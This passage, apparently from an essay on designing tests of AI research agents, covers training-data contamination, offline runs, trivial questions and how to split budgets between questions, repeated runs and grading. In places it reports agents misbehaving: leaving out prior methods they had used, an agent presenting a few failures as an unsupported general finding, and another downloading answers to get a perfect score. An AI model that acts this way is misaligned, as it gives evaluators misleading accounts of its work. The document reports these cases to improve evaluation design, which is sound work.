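Sol's small gain also seems to have come from earlier methods in its training data. The cutoff excluded SDPO but not the work before it. That is unavoidable, and human researchers build on earlier work too. The fault was that the models barely acknowledged existing methods in their write-ups, even where their reasoning showed that they had used them.

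Before Owen and Bye finished their report, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra, the top scorer, even searched the starting code for "SDPO". Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, abandoned it after several negative experiments, and then presented as its main novelty a change that contributed little to its score. Both did better than the older models, but neither matched the original paper's result. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the full text of the paper, and its result was still worse than the paper's.

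These extra runs make the main result easier to interpret. If an agent can't match SDPO even with the paper, it must have some trouble carrying out the method, so a lack of ideas can't fully explain its low score without the paper. Designers of similar tests could run each model both with and without the answer, if their budget allows. A large difference between the scores would suggest that inventing the method was the difficult part.

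Comparing agents with a published paper also sets a high standard, because many human ideas don't work well enough to publish. A human team with the same starting point and 3,000 GPU-hours might also fail to match SDPO. Because the test used only one paper, the agents might have done much better or worse on another.

### The nanoGPT contest without the internet

In Prime Intellect's earlier experiments on the contest to train a small language model in fewer steps, agents struggled to come up with new ideas. The company suspected that the agents were focusing too much on other people's submissions, which are public online. It removed internet access for its August 2026 study.

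The study covered 153 runs by 18 models. Agents started from a script that took 3,290 steps. They knew a better method existed but had to find the improvements themselves. The latest claimed human record was 2,600 steps, 690 fewer than the starting script.

Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists the best validated run for each model. These are the top five models, with their progress after one day calculated from the listed step counts:

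| Model | Fewest steps | Share of gap closed | Share after 24 hours | Length of run in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 40.6% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 35.5% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 23.9% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 15.9% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% | 18.8% | 6.1 |

The final figures partly reflect how long each run lasted. The 24-hour figures are fairer, but two runs of the same model were typically about 54 steps apart at that point, or 8% of the gap, so the small differences in that column may mean little.

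None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Agents reduced the number of training steps by limiting the size of updates, keeping the learning rate high for longer, or averaging the model's parameters near the end of training, among other changes. All the successful changes resembled published techniques.

Without internet access, the models could still use what they had learned in training. Their training cutoffs differed, so some may have been trained on more of the relevant papers than others. Prime Intellect thinks this is acceptable because most of the models found similar ideas. That is only partly reassuring, because models trained on the same papers would also find similar ideas.

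There is better evidence that memory didn't decide the ranking. Prime Intellect found that the strongest models differed from the rest mainly in how they ran experiments. For example, they repeated tests with borderline results and retried ideas that had failed under an earlier version of the script. Fable 5 needed 811 experiments to reach its best result, which suggests that it hadn't simply memorized a finished solution. Knowing that a technique exists probably helped, but the agent still had to find out which ones worked together.

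Fable 5 closed most of the gap in this contest but made no improvement in InnovationEval. It may do better when useful ideas are already in the literature, but the contest also gives quick feedback on a single number. The two tests differ in many other ways too, so the comparison can't show how much prior knowledge helped.

Prime Intellect also can't tell whether the lack of new methods comes from a limit of the models or from the nature of the contest. An agent gets the same credit for saving 50 steps with a published technique as with an original one, so it has little reason to look for something new.

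For tasks like this, designers can also give agents the best public solution at the start, so that repeating it earns nothing. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test in which agents had to speed up the training of an image classifier, starting from a program that took 1.98 seconds. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve on it, so the evaluators let them start from an older program that took 2.59 seconds. This gave them more room to improve, but they could then have cut the training time by recalling parts of the faster program.

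With an open question, designers could give every agent the closest published study and ask something the study left unanswered. Remembering the study would then give no agent an advantage.

### How long a question stays usable

Once an answer is published, any agent with unrestricted web access can find it. An agent without web access can still be tested on the question until a new model is released with the answer in its training data. For a question based on a recent paper, this can leave very little time for testing.

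Suppose a company releases a model every four months, each with a training cutoff six months before its release, and a paper comes out in January. The model released in May has a November cutoff, so its training data doesn't include the paper. The model released in September has a March cutoff, so its training data may include it. If designers take five months to find the paper, build the task and test it, they have about three months left to use the task on the company's latest model. The timing was similar for SDPO's question. The paper appeared in January, and models with knowledge of it were in use by early October.

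After its answer is published, a question still works for older models because their training data doesn't change. Companies may withdraw some of these models, but those that people can download and run themselves remain available. However, scores on an old question are misleading as a measure of progress, because newer models are more likely to know the answer and may score higher without being better at research.

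Replacing the question avoids this, but the new one may be easier or harder. Designers can check by running at least one older model on both questions. If its score changes a lot, the questions differ in difficulty, though one model can't provide an exact correction. Owen and Bye plan to expand and repeat their test, so they will need a supply of new papers and will face the same problem each time.

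Evaluators can also shorten the time a question stays useful by publishing their results. Prime Intellect released detailed logs of its agents' work, including many of the experiments that led to the 2,726-step result. Anyone can check that work, but future models may also train on it. Some designers put a distinctive string of characters in their files so that companies can exclude those files from training data. This works only if companies look for the string, and it doesn't remove copies or summaries that leave it out.

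### What secrecy and isolation cost

Keeping a question secret delays contamination, but outsiders can't check whether it was clear, fair or worth asking, or run the same test on another model. Ghosh, ariG23498 and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* that private methods, code and data make an evaluation harder for others to scrutinize or build on. This matters especially for open questions, because a reader can't judge a grade without knowing what the agent had to find out.

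Missing information is a common problem even with published benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks and couldn't reach a verdict on four for lack of information. Secrecy is only one possible reason for missing information, but keeping a benchmark's questions secret would make such a review harder.

Designers can reduce the drawbacks of keeping questions private by letting a few outside researchers inspect them under a confidentiality agreement. Before the test, they can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each brief, a short code calculated from its text. When they release the brief later, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that nobody changed the wording after seeing the results. This would rule out one way of making the results look better, though it wouldn't show that the question was good.

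Another option is to release only some of the questions. Synthetic Sciences plans to make 15 of its 25 problems public. If a later model improves much more on those 15 than on the other ten, contamination may be the reason. But with so few problems, a modest difference could easily be due to chance, and the two groups may differ in difficulty.

Cutting off web access creates a different problem, because an agent must then rely on memory where researchers would normally read papers, look up software documentation and check whether an idea is new. A poor score may therefore partly reflect missing information. The agent might also rediscover a published method and mistake it for a new one. In the InnovationEval runs, the models' reasoning showed that they knew about the earlier work, so ignorance doesn't explain why they didn't mention it.

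Offline tests also can't measure how well an agent finds and uses earlier research. But reviewers criticized the agents in the two shadow evaluations for engaging shallowly with prior work even though the agents had open web access, according to R&D World, a trade publication. Prime Intellect tried a tool for searching papers in a few runs and found the models slightly more creative without access to such material. A few runs can't establish a general rule, but reading less may sometimes help an agent that would otherwise copy what it finds.

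The company plans to explore partial internet access. One version would give the agent a fixed library of papers and documentation, all dated before the answer became public. The agent could then do a literature review, and every model would have the same sources. Designers would still have to check the library for earlier drafts of the answer and for similar results under other names, and update it as they replaced questions. The library would not address answers already in a model's training data, so designers would have to test for those separately.

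## Excluding questions that can be answered trivially

A question can be new and affordable and still need no research. Suppose designers ask an agent whether a small language model gets worse at arithmetic when half of its parameters, chosen at random, are set to zero. Perhaps nobody has published the answer for that exact model, but anyone in the field would say yes. The agent could give the correct answer with plausible reasoning and without running any experiments.

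Answers can be cheap for different reasons, and each reason needs its own check.

| Why the answer is cheap | Example | Check before the test |
|---|---|---|
| People can predict it | Whether removing half of a model's parameters hurts its arithmetic | Ask experts and models for the result before running anything |
| Routine tuning reaches it | How to lower a small model's prediction error within a day | Run an automatic search over the settings, and a weak agent |
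| The wording is loose | Whether a model has "lost" a skill, with no rule on what counts as evidence | Write the laziest answer that fits the brief and show it to a grader |

### Asking for predictions first

For the first check, designers list the possible results and ask several people, and several models without tools, how likely each one is. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, explains that a researcher who can accurately predict an experiment's outcome doesn't need to run it.

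The check is only as reliable as the predictors. Wen, Si and colleagues compared language models with human experts in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). Each test item described a research goal and two methods, such as two ways of getting a language model to break its rules. The predictor had to say which method did better on most of the benchmarks. A language model extracted the methods and results from conference papers, and the team compared only methods from the same paper, since settings may differ between papers. Sixteen students then checked the test items against the papers.

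This produced 1,585 pairs for testing and 6,000 for training. Each test pair included at least one method published after June 1, 2024, the knowledge cutoff of the main model, GPT-4.1. The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the training pairs and added a tool that found and summarized earlier papers. The team also recruited 25 experts in language processing, five for each of five topics, who spent about nine minutes on each prediction.

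| Predictor | Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with paper search | All 1,585 | 77% |
| Ordinary GPT-4.1 with paper search | All 1,585 | 51.9% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with paper search | 45 on language processing | 64.4% |
| Majority vote of five experts | The same 45 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | The same 45 | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with paper search | 33 from unpublished work | 63.6% |

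The 77% is the strongest result. Papers usually report that the new method won, so a model could do well by always picking the newer one, but accuracy was about the same whether the newer method had won or lost. The comparison with experts is less secure. The system got 29 of the 45 pairs right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. It got 21 of the 33 unpublished pairs right, and guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

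The ordinary model may also be better than it looks. Wen and colleagues asked about each pair twice, swapping the order of the methods, and marked the model wrong if its two answers disagreed. A model that answered at random both times would score only 25%.

Even a specially trained system is wrong about nearly a quarter of such comparisons, so most of them are probably not trivial. Some will be, though, and experts seem good at identifying them. In *SciPredict* (2026), a similar test in the natural sciences, experts predicted only about 20% of results correctly, but they got 80% right on the questions they considered most predictable and 5% on those they considered impossible to predict. Models had similar overall accuracy, between 14% and 26%, but their confidence did not show which predictions to trust. If this also holds in machine learning, an expert's confident answer gives designers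 a much better reason to drop a question than a model's equally confident one.

Newer models make useful predictions about machine learning. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), five models predicted how much various experiment ideas would change the result of a training run. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, and its predictions explained about half of the variation, but all five models underestimated large changes. Dropping every question for which models predict a small effect would therefore exclude some of the most surprising questions.

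Predictors should also see everything the agent will be able to see. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), which drew on over 2,600 records of past experiments, found that knowledge from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results by 0.27. An expert who reads only the brief may be unable to predict a result that an agent could easily predict from a log of similar runs in its starting files.

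Chance limits how accurately any model can predict an experiment's result. *TasteVal* reran 24 experiments nine times each with new seeds to estimate the error that even a perfect predictor would make. If a model's errors are already close to that level, running the experiment will add very little information.

A question with a predictable answer can still be worth asking, because the agent has to provide evidence. Suppose a model gets worse at arithmetic after training on poetry, and experts agree that it still has the ability but has stopped using it. Designers could then ask about something the experts disagree on, such as how much poetry training it takes before worked sums in the prompt no longer restore the model's original accuracy.

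### Tuned baselines and weak agents

When the question is how to do something better, an agent can often just adjust the existing method's settings. Doing this may be useful, but a program can do it without understanding the problem.

In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested this on autoresearch, a public project in which an agent edits the training script of a language model with about 50 million parameters. They automatically extracted 14 settings from the script, chose a range for each, and let standard search programs try combinations. Each trial took five minutes on one GPU, and each method had 24 hours of training time and three repeats.

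The share of the possible improvement that tuning achieves is

share from tuning = (starting error − tuned error) ÷ (starting error − best known error).

The table applies the same calculation to all the methods, using the best result in the study as the best known error:

| Method | Prediction error (bits per byte) | Share of the best improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting settings | 0.991 | 0% |
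| Random search | 0.9873 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 editing the code | 0.9770 | 82% |
| TPE, a search program that learns from earlier trials | 0.9768 | 83% |
| Another search program guided by Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 100% |

TPE and the agent performed about equally well, since the gap between them is much smaller than the variation between repeats. An agent that reached 0.977 here would only have matched what a search program can do. Newer agents may well do better than Opus 4.6, and designers could leave room to measure this by starting every agent from the tuned settings.

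The same check helps with open questions that compare methods. If the agent will be asked to explain why a new training method beats an old one, designers should first tune the old method as carefully as the new one. The difference may disappear, and then the agent would have nothing to explain.

A weak agent can reveal low-effort answers that a search program can't produce, such as a confident essay with one small experiment. Designers can give the question to an older model for an hour or two and show its work to a grader. The two shadow questions passed this test because the pilot runs without reasoning produced papers too poor to send to the authors.

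Reading how the agent got its answer is also useful. *HealthAgentBench* (2026), a set of 75 health-care tasks, runs several leading agents on each new task and checks the transcripts. It redesigns the task if an agent found an unintended shortcut, such as a scoring script left where the agent could read it, or if several different answers would be reasonable.

### How much room is left

The evaluators who had agents speed up the training of an image classifier said they chose that task because it was very well defined, people had put some effort into improving the record, and nobody had optimized it very aggressively. The amount of earlier work matters because an agent can probably improve the result with ordinary tricks if nobody has worked on the problem, while even a good researcher might find nothing in a day if hundreds of people have competed on it for years.

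Claude Fable 5 started from the best public program and cut the training time by 7.6%. Its main idea was to train on smaller images at first, which is common in other speed contests but had not appeared in this one. The other two models had to start from the older program and cut their measured time by about 23%. This larger improvement involved less research, because most of it came from shortening the training schedule, which the evaluators had lengthened so that the starting program would reliably reach the required accuracy.

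The room for improvement can also vary widely within one set of tasks. Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues (2026), in *AIRS-Bench*, took 20 tasks from machine learning papers, each with a dataset, a metric and a published human record. They tested 14 combinations of model and scaffold, with 24 hours on one GPU per run and at least ten runs per task. Agents beat the record on four tasks in at least one run:

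| Task | Human record | Best agent | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether one sentence follows from another | 0.905 | 0.931 | Combined two fine-tuned language models |
| Rate how similar two sentences are | 0.85 | 0.89 | Averaged the ratings of three models |
| Work out what a pronoun refers to | 0.85 | 0.88 | Fine-tuned a newer model in the ordinary way |
| Forecast ride-share data (lower is better) | 1.185 | 1.153 | Trained an older type of network on the task's data |

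Some of these records were fairly easy to beat. The pronoun record came from a 2020 paper, and the forecasting record from a general-purpose model that nobody had fine-tuned on that dataset. The agents' methods were sensible, but most machine learning engineers would have thought of them.

To compare tasks with different metrics, Lupidi and colleagues scored each run by its distance from a perfect result:

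score = log(worst run's distance ÷ agent's distance) ÷ log(worst run's distance ÷ record's distance).

The worst run gets 0 and the human record gets 1. The scale is logarithmic, so raising accuracy from 90% to 99% counts as much as raising it from 99% to 99.9%. Average scores ranged from 0.48 on the two sentence tasks to 0.00 on writing programs and answering questions about financial reports. The team had built about 100 tasks and chose these 20 so that the agents' averages and rankings would stay nearly the same. This saved a lot of computing, but it wasn't meant to make the records equally hard to beat.

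A task on which agents average very low scores can still have a trivial answer. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger agent on the same 20 tasks with eight GPUs for about three days. It beat 11 of the recorded results, but the team checked the code by hand and found only six of those solutions free of integrity problems. On the financial questions, where earlier agents had averaged 0.00, the new agent downloaded the answers and got a perfect score. The six clean results came mostly from combining models and similar contest techniques, which *AIRA2* distinguishes from fundamental advances.

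One easy task can also distort a summary of results across tasks. In *When AI Designs AI* (2026), agents matched or beat the best human result in 10 of 72 configurations, but eight of those were on one task, GoEmotions. On the other five tasks, they did so in 2 of 60. Designers can reduce this problem by spending a day making routine improvements to the best human result on each task before testing agents, and by reporting each task separately.

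Open questions have no best previous result to compare against, but designers can roughly estimate how much room a question leaves for improvement by considering how an expert would grade the acceptable answer that takes the least effort. If that answer would get a 5 out of 6, an agent has almost no room to show that it can do better.

### The wording of two questions

In their survey before the shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues asked the twelve collaborators whether the agents would take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid, such as trivializing the question. Ten said yes and two said it depended. The briefs already contained several requirements that rule out easy answers.

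For the persona question, the agent had to produce a method for shifting behaviour in a chosen direction, evidence on whether the traits are independent and can be combined, and a test of how the traits affect some behaviour it hadn't trained directly.

The second question was about prior-fitted networks, or PFNs, the family of models that includes TabPFN. A PFN reads labelled examples as part of its input and makes predictions without further training. The agent had to design a detector that flags when a PFN's accuracy on new, unlabelled data is materially worse than on familiar data. It also had to explain why its approach depends on the model being a PFN and would fail or do worse with older kinds of model.

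| Question | Requirement | Cheap answer it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | Change the model's weights | Tell the model in a prompt to be cheerful |
| Personas | Show whether traits are independent and combine | Train a few separate styles and call them dimensions |
| Personas | Test a behaviour the agent didn't train | Train a trait, then measure the same trait |
| PFNs | Raise the alarm only when accuracy falls | Flag every change in the data, including harmless ones |
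| PFNs | Use no labels for the new data | Count the model's mistakes |
| PFNs | Justify the detector in theory and test it | Report a score that happened to work on a few datasets |
| PFNs | Explain why the method depends on PFNs | Reuse a general-purpose detector |

These requirements left some gaps. For example, the persona brief required measurement, but the measure didn't have to be independent of the training. The agent trained models on text typical of each trait, then scored them mainly by counting words typical of that trait. David Africa pointed out in the review that this could be circular, because a model could score well by learning the vocabulary without changing much else.

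### The retreat to a negative result

The PFN question had a larger gap. Its requirements described what a working detector had to do, but not what the agent had to show before concluding that none was possible.

Within the first 14 hours, the agent considered and rejected six approaches. It had more than 100 hours left, but it didn't change direction again. It decided to write a paper arguing that signals inside a PFN offer no advantage for this purpose, and recommended a general-purpose detector instead, which the brief had ruled out as the main contribution. In the review, Viet Nguyen called the step from a few failures to a general conclusion "a huge leap".

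Kirgis and colleagues suggest that their setup may have contributed to the unsupported claim, because the agent had to submit a paper and could not abstain. An agent that must write a paper after several failed experiments can either start again or present the failures as a finding. The agent might not have made the claim if it could have submitted a short report saying "I tried these six approaches and don't know whether a seventh would work".

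That explains the form of the paper better than why the agent stopped early. The agent could have started again by giving the question to a subagent (a separate copy with its own instructions) that knew nothing about the failed attempts. The persona agent also settled early. It planned to spend up to 48 hours comparing three methods but committed to the first after about five hours. An option to abstain would probably have made the PFN agent's report more honest, but I doubt it would have led to a better detector.

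Abstaining can also become a trivial answer if an agent can do it after an hour without penalty. Requiring a minimum amount of exploration doesn't fully solve this. The agents had instructions not to start writing for 48 hours unless a subagent judged the exploration sufficient, but both still settled too soon. Designers could instead give partial credit for abstaining, based on how much the agent had convincingly ruled out.

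They can also set a standard for negative answers in the brief. For example, they can require a positive control, which shows that the experiment can detect an effect known to be there. The PFN agent could have altered a model so that its internal signals clearly revealed a drop in accuracy, then checked whether its tests detected this. If they didn't, its six failures would be little evidence about PFNs.

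### What each requirement gives away

A good researcher would also think of a positive control without being told, so once the brief asks for one, graders can't tell whether the agent would have included it on its own. The persona requirements have the same problem, because checking whether traits are independent and whether they affect untrained behaviour is a large part of designing that study.

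The background supplied with the PFN question revealed even more. It named several existing detectors and explained why they were unsuitable. It also listed features of PFNs that a detector could use, including the labelled examples in the input and access to gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would affect its output. The agent later tested signals based on attention to those examples and on gradients. The background may partly explain why this agent's first hypotheses resembled the authors'.

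I think designers should add requirements about what the evidence must show before they add requirements about how to get it. "The alarm must stay silent when accuracy hasn't changed" rules out a trivial detector and leaves the agent to design the experiment. "Compare poetry with prose, code and legal text, using five seeds each" also prevents a careless answer, but the designer has then done most of the planning. If the budget allows, designers can run the same agent with a short brief and a detailed one. A much better paper from the detailed brief would suggest that the agent can carry out a study but has trouble planning one.

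### Removing questions that current models can answer

Running the best available agents on every candidate question and removing the ones they answer easily produces a test that is hard for those agents by construction. Their low scores are therefore weak evidence of how often they can answer research questions in general.

Suppose an agent can reliably answer 60 of 100 candidate questions. If designers remove those 60, it will score zero on the remaining 40. A second agent that can also answer 60 of the original 100, but whose successes are independent of the first agent's, will answer about 24 of the remaining 40, or 60%. The two agents are equally good on the full set, but the second looks far better because the designers used the first to filter the questions.

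Designers can avoid much of this by filtering with a search program or an old model that they don't plan to test. If they do use current agents, they should publish which agents they used and how many questions they removed. Before removing a question, they should also check how the agent answered it. An agent that settles the poetry question with 20 careful training runs has done the research the designers wanted to test, so the question should stay.

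## Dividing the budget among questions, repeated runs and grading

Designers must decide how many of the usable questions to include and how many times each agent should attempt each one. A single run may be unusually lucky or unlucky, but every repeat uses money that could have funded another question.

### The best number of runs

Suppose designers want one agent's average score on a certain kind of question. With Q questions, R runs on each, F for finding and preparing a question, and c for one run with its grading, the cost formula given earlier becomes

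total cost = Q × (F + R × c).

The agent's typical score differs from question to question (question variance), and its score on the same question differs from run to run (run variance). The standard error, which measures how far the average is likely to be from the true one, is given by

squared standard error = (question variance + run variance ÷ R) ÷ Q.

Repeating each question more times reduces only the variance between runs, while adding questions also reduces the variance between questions. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the total number of runs is fixed and new questions cost nothing, adding questions is always better than repeating them.

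New open questions aren't free, however. To find the best R, replace Q with total cost ÷ (F + R × c) and multiply out:

total cost × squared standard error = F × question variance + c × run variance + R × c × question variance + F × run variance ÷ R.

Only the last two terms depend on R. One grows as R increases and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

R = √(F × run variance ÷ (c × question variance)).

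For example, suppose the budget is $90,000, F = $6,000, c = $1,500 and the variances are equal. Then R = √4 = 2 and each question costs $9,000, so Q = 10. The table compares this split with other ways to spend the money, in units of the standard deviation between questions.

| Runs per question | Questions | Standard error for questions of this kind | Standard error for these questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
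| 1 | 12 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| 16 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| 56 | 1 | 1.01 | 0.13 |

Designers don't need to know the variances exactly, because anything from one to four runs per question gives nearly the same precision. Spending the whole budget on one question gives much less. Even with the best design, if the agent's typical scores differ between questions by about one point on a six-point reviewing scale, its average score is uncertain by roughly 0.8 points either way. Halving that uncertainty would cost $360,000.

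When several agents attempt each question, c must include the cost of all their runs. With four agents, c rises to $6,000 and the best R falls to one.

### How much runs vary

The same choice comes up in clinical trials, where researchers can measure more patients or measure each patient more often. A'Hern (2021), in *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency*, calculates that measuring each patient twice helps as much as enrolling 48% more patients if differences between patients make up 35% of the variance, but adds little if they make up 85%.

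For AI systems, the amount of variation between repeated runs differs widely. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model solved about 80% of the problems either every time or never, so repeats added little information. Mustahsan and colleagues found much more variation between runs for a weaker model on the hardest questions in GAIA, a set of questions that require searching and reasoning.

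| Test | Run variance ÷ question variance | Best R if F is four times c |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems, typical model | 0.28 | 1 |
| GAIA, hardest level, GPT-5 | 0.6 | 2 |
| GAIA, hardest level, GPT-4o | 2.3 | 3 |
| ResearchGym, GPT-5 | Roughly 5 to 12 | 4 to 7 |

The last row is a rough calculation from the averages and spreads that Garikaparthi and colleagues report for five tasks with three runs each. It is a range because they give two different spreads for one task, and with so few runs the true ratio could easily lie outside it. Still, it suggests that long research tasks vary more between runs than short coding problems do. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) also reports large differences between runs, in over 18,000 attempts at four scientific tasks. About 54% of the variation in scores came from repeating the same set-up, rather than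 from changing the model, time limit or instructions.

Designers who run each question only once can't separate the two variances. Zhou, Wen and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per question. If the questions are expensive, designers could pilot only a few of them.

### Comparing two agents

Designers often care more about which of two agents is better than about either agent's average score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving both agents the same questions and analysing the difference in their scores on each one. A hard question usually lowers both scores, so much of the variance between questions cancels out in the difference.

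Suppose that in the $90,000 example the two agents' typical scores have a correlation of 0.8 across questions. Testing each agent on its own five questions, with two runs per question, gives a standard error of 0.77 for the difference between their scores. If the agents share six questions and each makes three runs per question, the standard error falls to 0.42 for the same money. Repeated runs are more valuable when the agents share questions, because comparing their scores then cancels most of the question variance but none of the run variance.

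### Questions are not a random sample

The formula treats the questions as random draws from a larger population. In practice, designers choose questions that fit the budget, come from willing researchers and pass several filters. The standard error doesn't include any bias from these choices, so twenty questions from one laboratory could give a precise average that is wrong for the rest of machine learning. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) similarly argues that extending a benchmark's result to future tasks requires an explicit account of how designers would draw those tasks.

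Designers can instead limit their claim to the questions they used. Question variance then no longer adds to the error, so the errors in the last column of the $90,000 table are smaller. An evaluation with one question and 56 runs has the smallest error in that column but the largest in the column before it.

Related questions also give less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Garikaparthi and colleagues' 39 sub-tasks come from only five papers, and an agent that misunderstands a paper's problem may fail every sub-task from that paper. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

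### Four designs compared

| Evaluation | Questions | Runs | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirgis and colleagues | 2 | 5, including 2 pilots | Days of expert review for each main paper |
| Garikaparthi and colleagues | 5 | 15 in the main test | A program |
| Prime Intellect | 1 | 153, by 18 models | A program |
| Chen and colleagues, ideas | 201 | One idea per task from each of 6 models | Two language models |

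The two shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues can show in detail how an agent fails, but they are too few to estimate how often. The median prediction in their survey was a 30% chance of a weak accept, and an agent with that chance on each question would fail both 49% of the time. The reviewers' very low scores are stronger evidence than the two rejections alone. Each question also had only one main run, so we can't tell how much a second attempt would have differed.

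ResearchGym's three runs per task give some idea of this. On average, the agent reached 39% of the published method's score, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Its best run on each task averaged 76%, so reporting only the best runs would have nearly doubled the result. More repeats would have been good value, since each run costs less than $50 for 12 hours on a GPU at an assumed $3 an hour plus $10 of model usage. If preparing a task cost even $1,250, five runs per task would be justified when the variance between runs equals the variance between tasks.

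With 153 runs on a single contest, Prime Intellect can estimate which models do better on that contest and how much each model's results vary. Because the contest is only one question, it can't estimate how much results vary between questions or tell whether the same models would lead on another. Its leaderboard lists each model's best run, which favours models with more attempts.

Chen and colleagues collected 201 workshop tasks, enough to measure a model's average score very precisely. If the spreads they print are standard deviations across tasks, the standard error of a model's overall idea score is below 0.03 on a ten-point scale. But adding tasks doesn't correct for a grader that is consistently too generous or too harsh. In a check on finished papers, their model judges gave an average of 3.73 for soundness and human experts gave 4.42. Chen and colleagues found no significant evidence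 that models disagreed with people more than people disagreed with each other, but as *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out, that doesn't establish that the two kinds of grading are equivalent.

The evaluation of finished papers covered only ten tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 4.70 overall and o4-mini 3.95, a difference of about 1.7 standard errors if their scores are treated as independent. Ten tasks are therefore too few to show with confidence which model did better, even before considering errors by the judges.

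### Why expert time may be the limit

The cost of running models probably didn't limit Chen and colleagues to ten tasks. Their most expensive model cost $2.40 per paper, so 201 papers would have cost about $480, but checking that many papers properly would have been much harder.

The made-up researcher from earlier needs five hours to prepare a question and 16 to review each paper. At $150 an hour, a review costs $2,400, more than the model usage in either main shadow run. Extra reviewers are also harder to get than extra GPUs, which designers with more money can rent within minutes. Only a few people may know a question well enough to grade it, and they have other work.

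The same formula applies when expert hours are the limit, with F = 5 hours per question and c = 16 hours per run. If the variances are equal, R = 0.56, so designers should run each question once. With 420 hours, they could run 20 questions once each, for a standard error of 0.32, or 11 questions twice each, for a standard error of 0.37. Under the same assumption of equal variances, a second run is worthwhile only when F is more than twice c.

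When programs do the grading, most of the grading cost is in F instead. Garikaparthi and colleagues call reliable grading the main bottleneck in adding tasks, because each scoring program must faithfully reproduce the original paper's evaluation. Once the program is written, each run costs little to grade, so evaluations graded by programs should usually repeat each question several times, while those graded by experts should spread their runs over more questions.

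Inconsistent reviewing also adds variance. In the two-committee NeurIPS experiments that Kirgis and colleagues cite, about half the variation in review scores was subjective. A second run with a different reviewer averages out some of the random variation in both the agent's work and the reviewer's scoring. If the same author grades every run on a question, that author's strictness affects every score, and repeating runs won't average it out.

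A possible compromise is to have a language model score every paper and experts grade a random sample, then use the experts' grades to correct the model's scores. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a square-root rule for splitting a budget between cheap scores and expensive trusted ones. In its example, the most precise split would have used trusted grades for about 17% of the outputs. With 20 papers, that is three or four, too few to correct much. The method also needs some good papers in the sample, because a correction based entirely on rejected papers may not work for a better agent's papers.

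### How much to spend on one run

Designers can reduce c by giving the agent less money, but some agents need a large budget to show what they can do. In July 2026 METR proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human would make equal progress on the same problem. The agent would make more progress than the human on any smaller budget, and less on any larger one.

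METR used the version of the nanoGPT contest where the goal is to train the model in the least time. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that people spend about 16 hours on each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six models then made one run each, with up to five days and $10,000 for model usage and GPUs. METR reran the agents' solutions many times because the scores recorded during the runs overstated progress.

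GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300, with Claude Opus 4.8 highest. These figures depend heavily on the estimated human cost. Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120 if a 1% improvement cost people $1,000, and $14,400, more than the run's budget, if it cost them $10,000.

The shape of the curves matters more for choosing a budget. The two oldest models levelled off early, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept gaining roughly the same amount each time spending doubled, into the thousands of dollars. A low cap would hide much of the difference between old and new models. But cutting the cap from $8,000 to $2,000 gives up only the gains from the last two doublings, and it pays for four times as many runs if grading costs little. METR ran each model only once, so it can't tell how much of the difference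 between any two curves is due to chance.

Rankings can also change with the budget. In Prime Intellect's study, Sonnet 5's best run was 60 steps ahead of Opus 4.8's after 24 hours, but Opus 4.8 finished 87 steps ahead after running a day longer. The early lead is close to the usual gap of about 54 steps between runs of one model, so chance may explain part of the reversal. There is also no obvious stopping point. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents used about 14,000 GPU-hours on this one problem in two weeks. At $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost $42,000, nearly half the example budget.

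These curves come from a contest with a fixed metric. An open question has no score to plot, and a half-finished study may be worth very little. Designers could have an agent save a draft after a quarter, half and all of its budget on a few pilot questions, then ask a grader to compare the drafts without knowing which is which. They should use the strongest agent they plan to test and the final version of the brief, since Wiedmann and colleagues found that extra time helped only when the agent had enough information or a capable enough model. If the last two drafts are equally good, the smaller budget is probably enough for that agent. If the final draft is clearly better, a larger budget may be worth paying for, especially if a $2,400 review follows each run, because doubling a $600 agent allowance would then raise the total cost of a run by only 20%.

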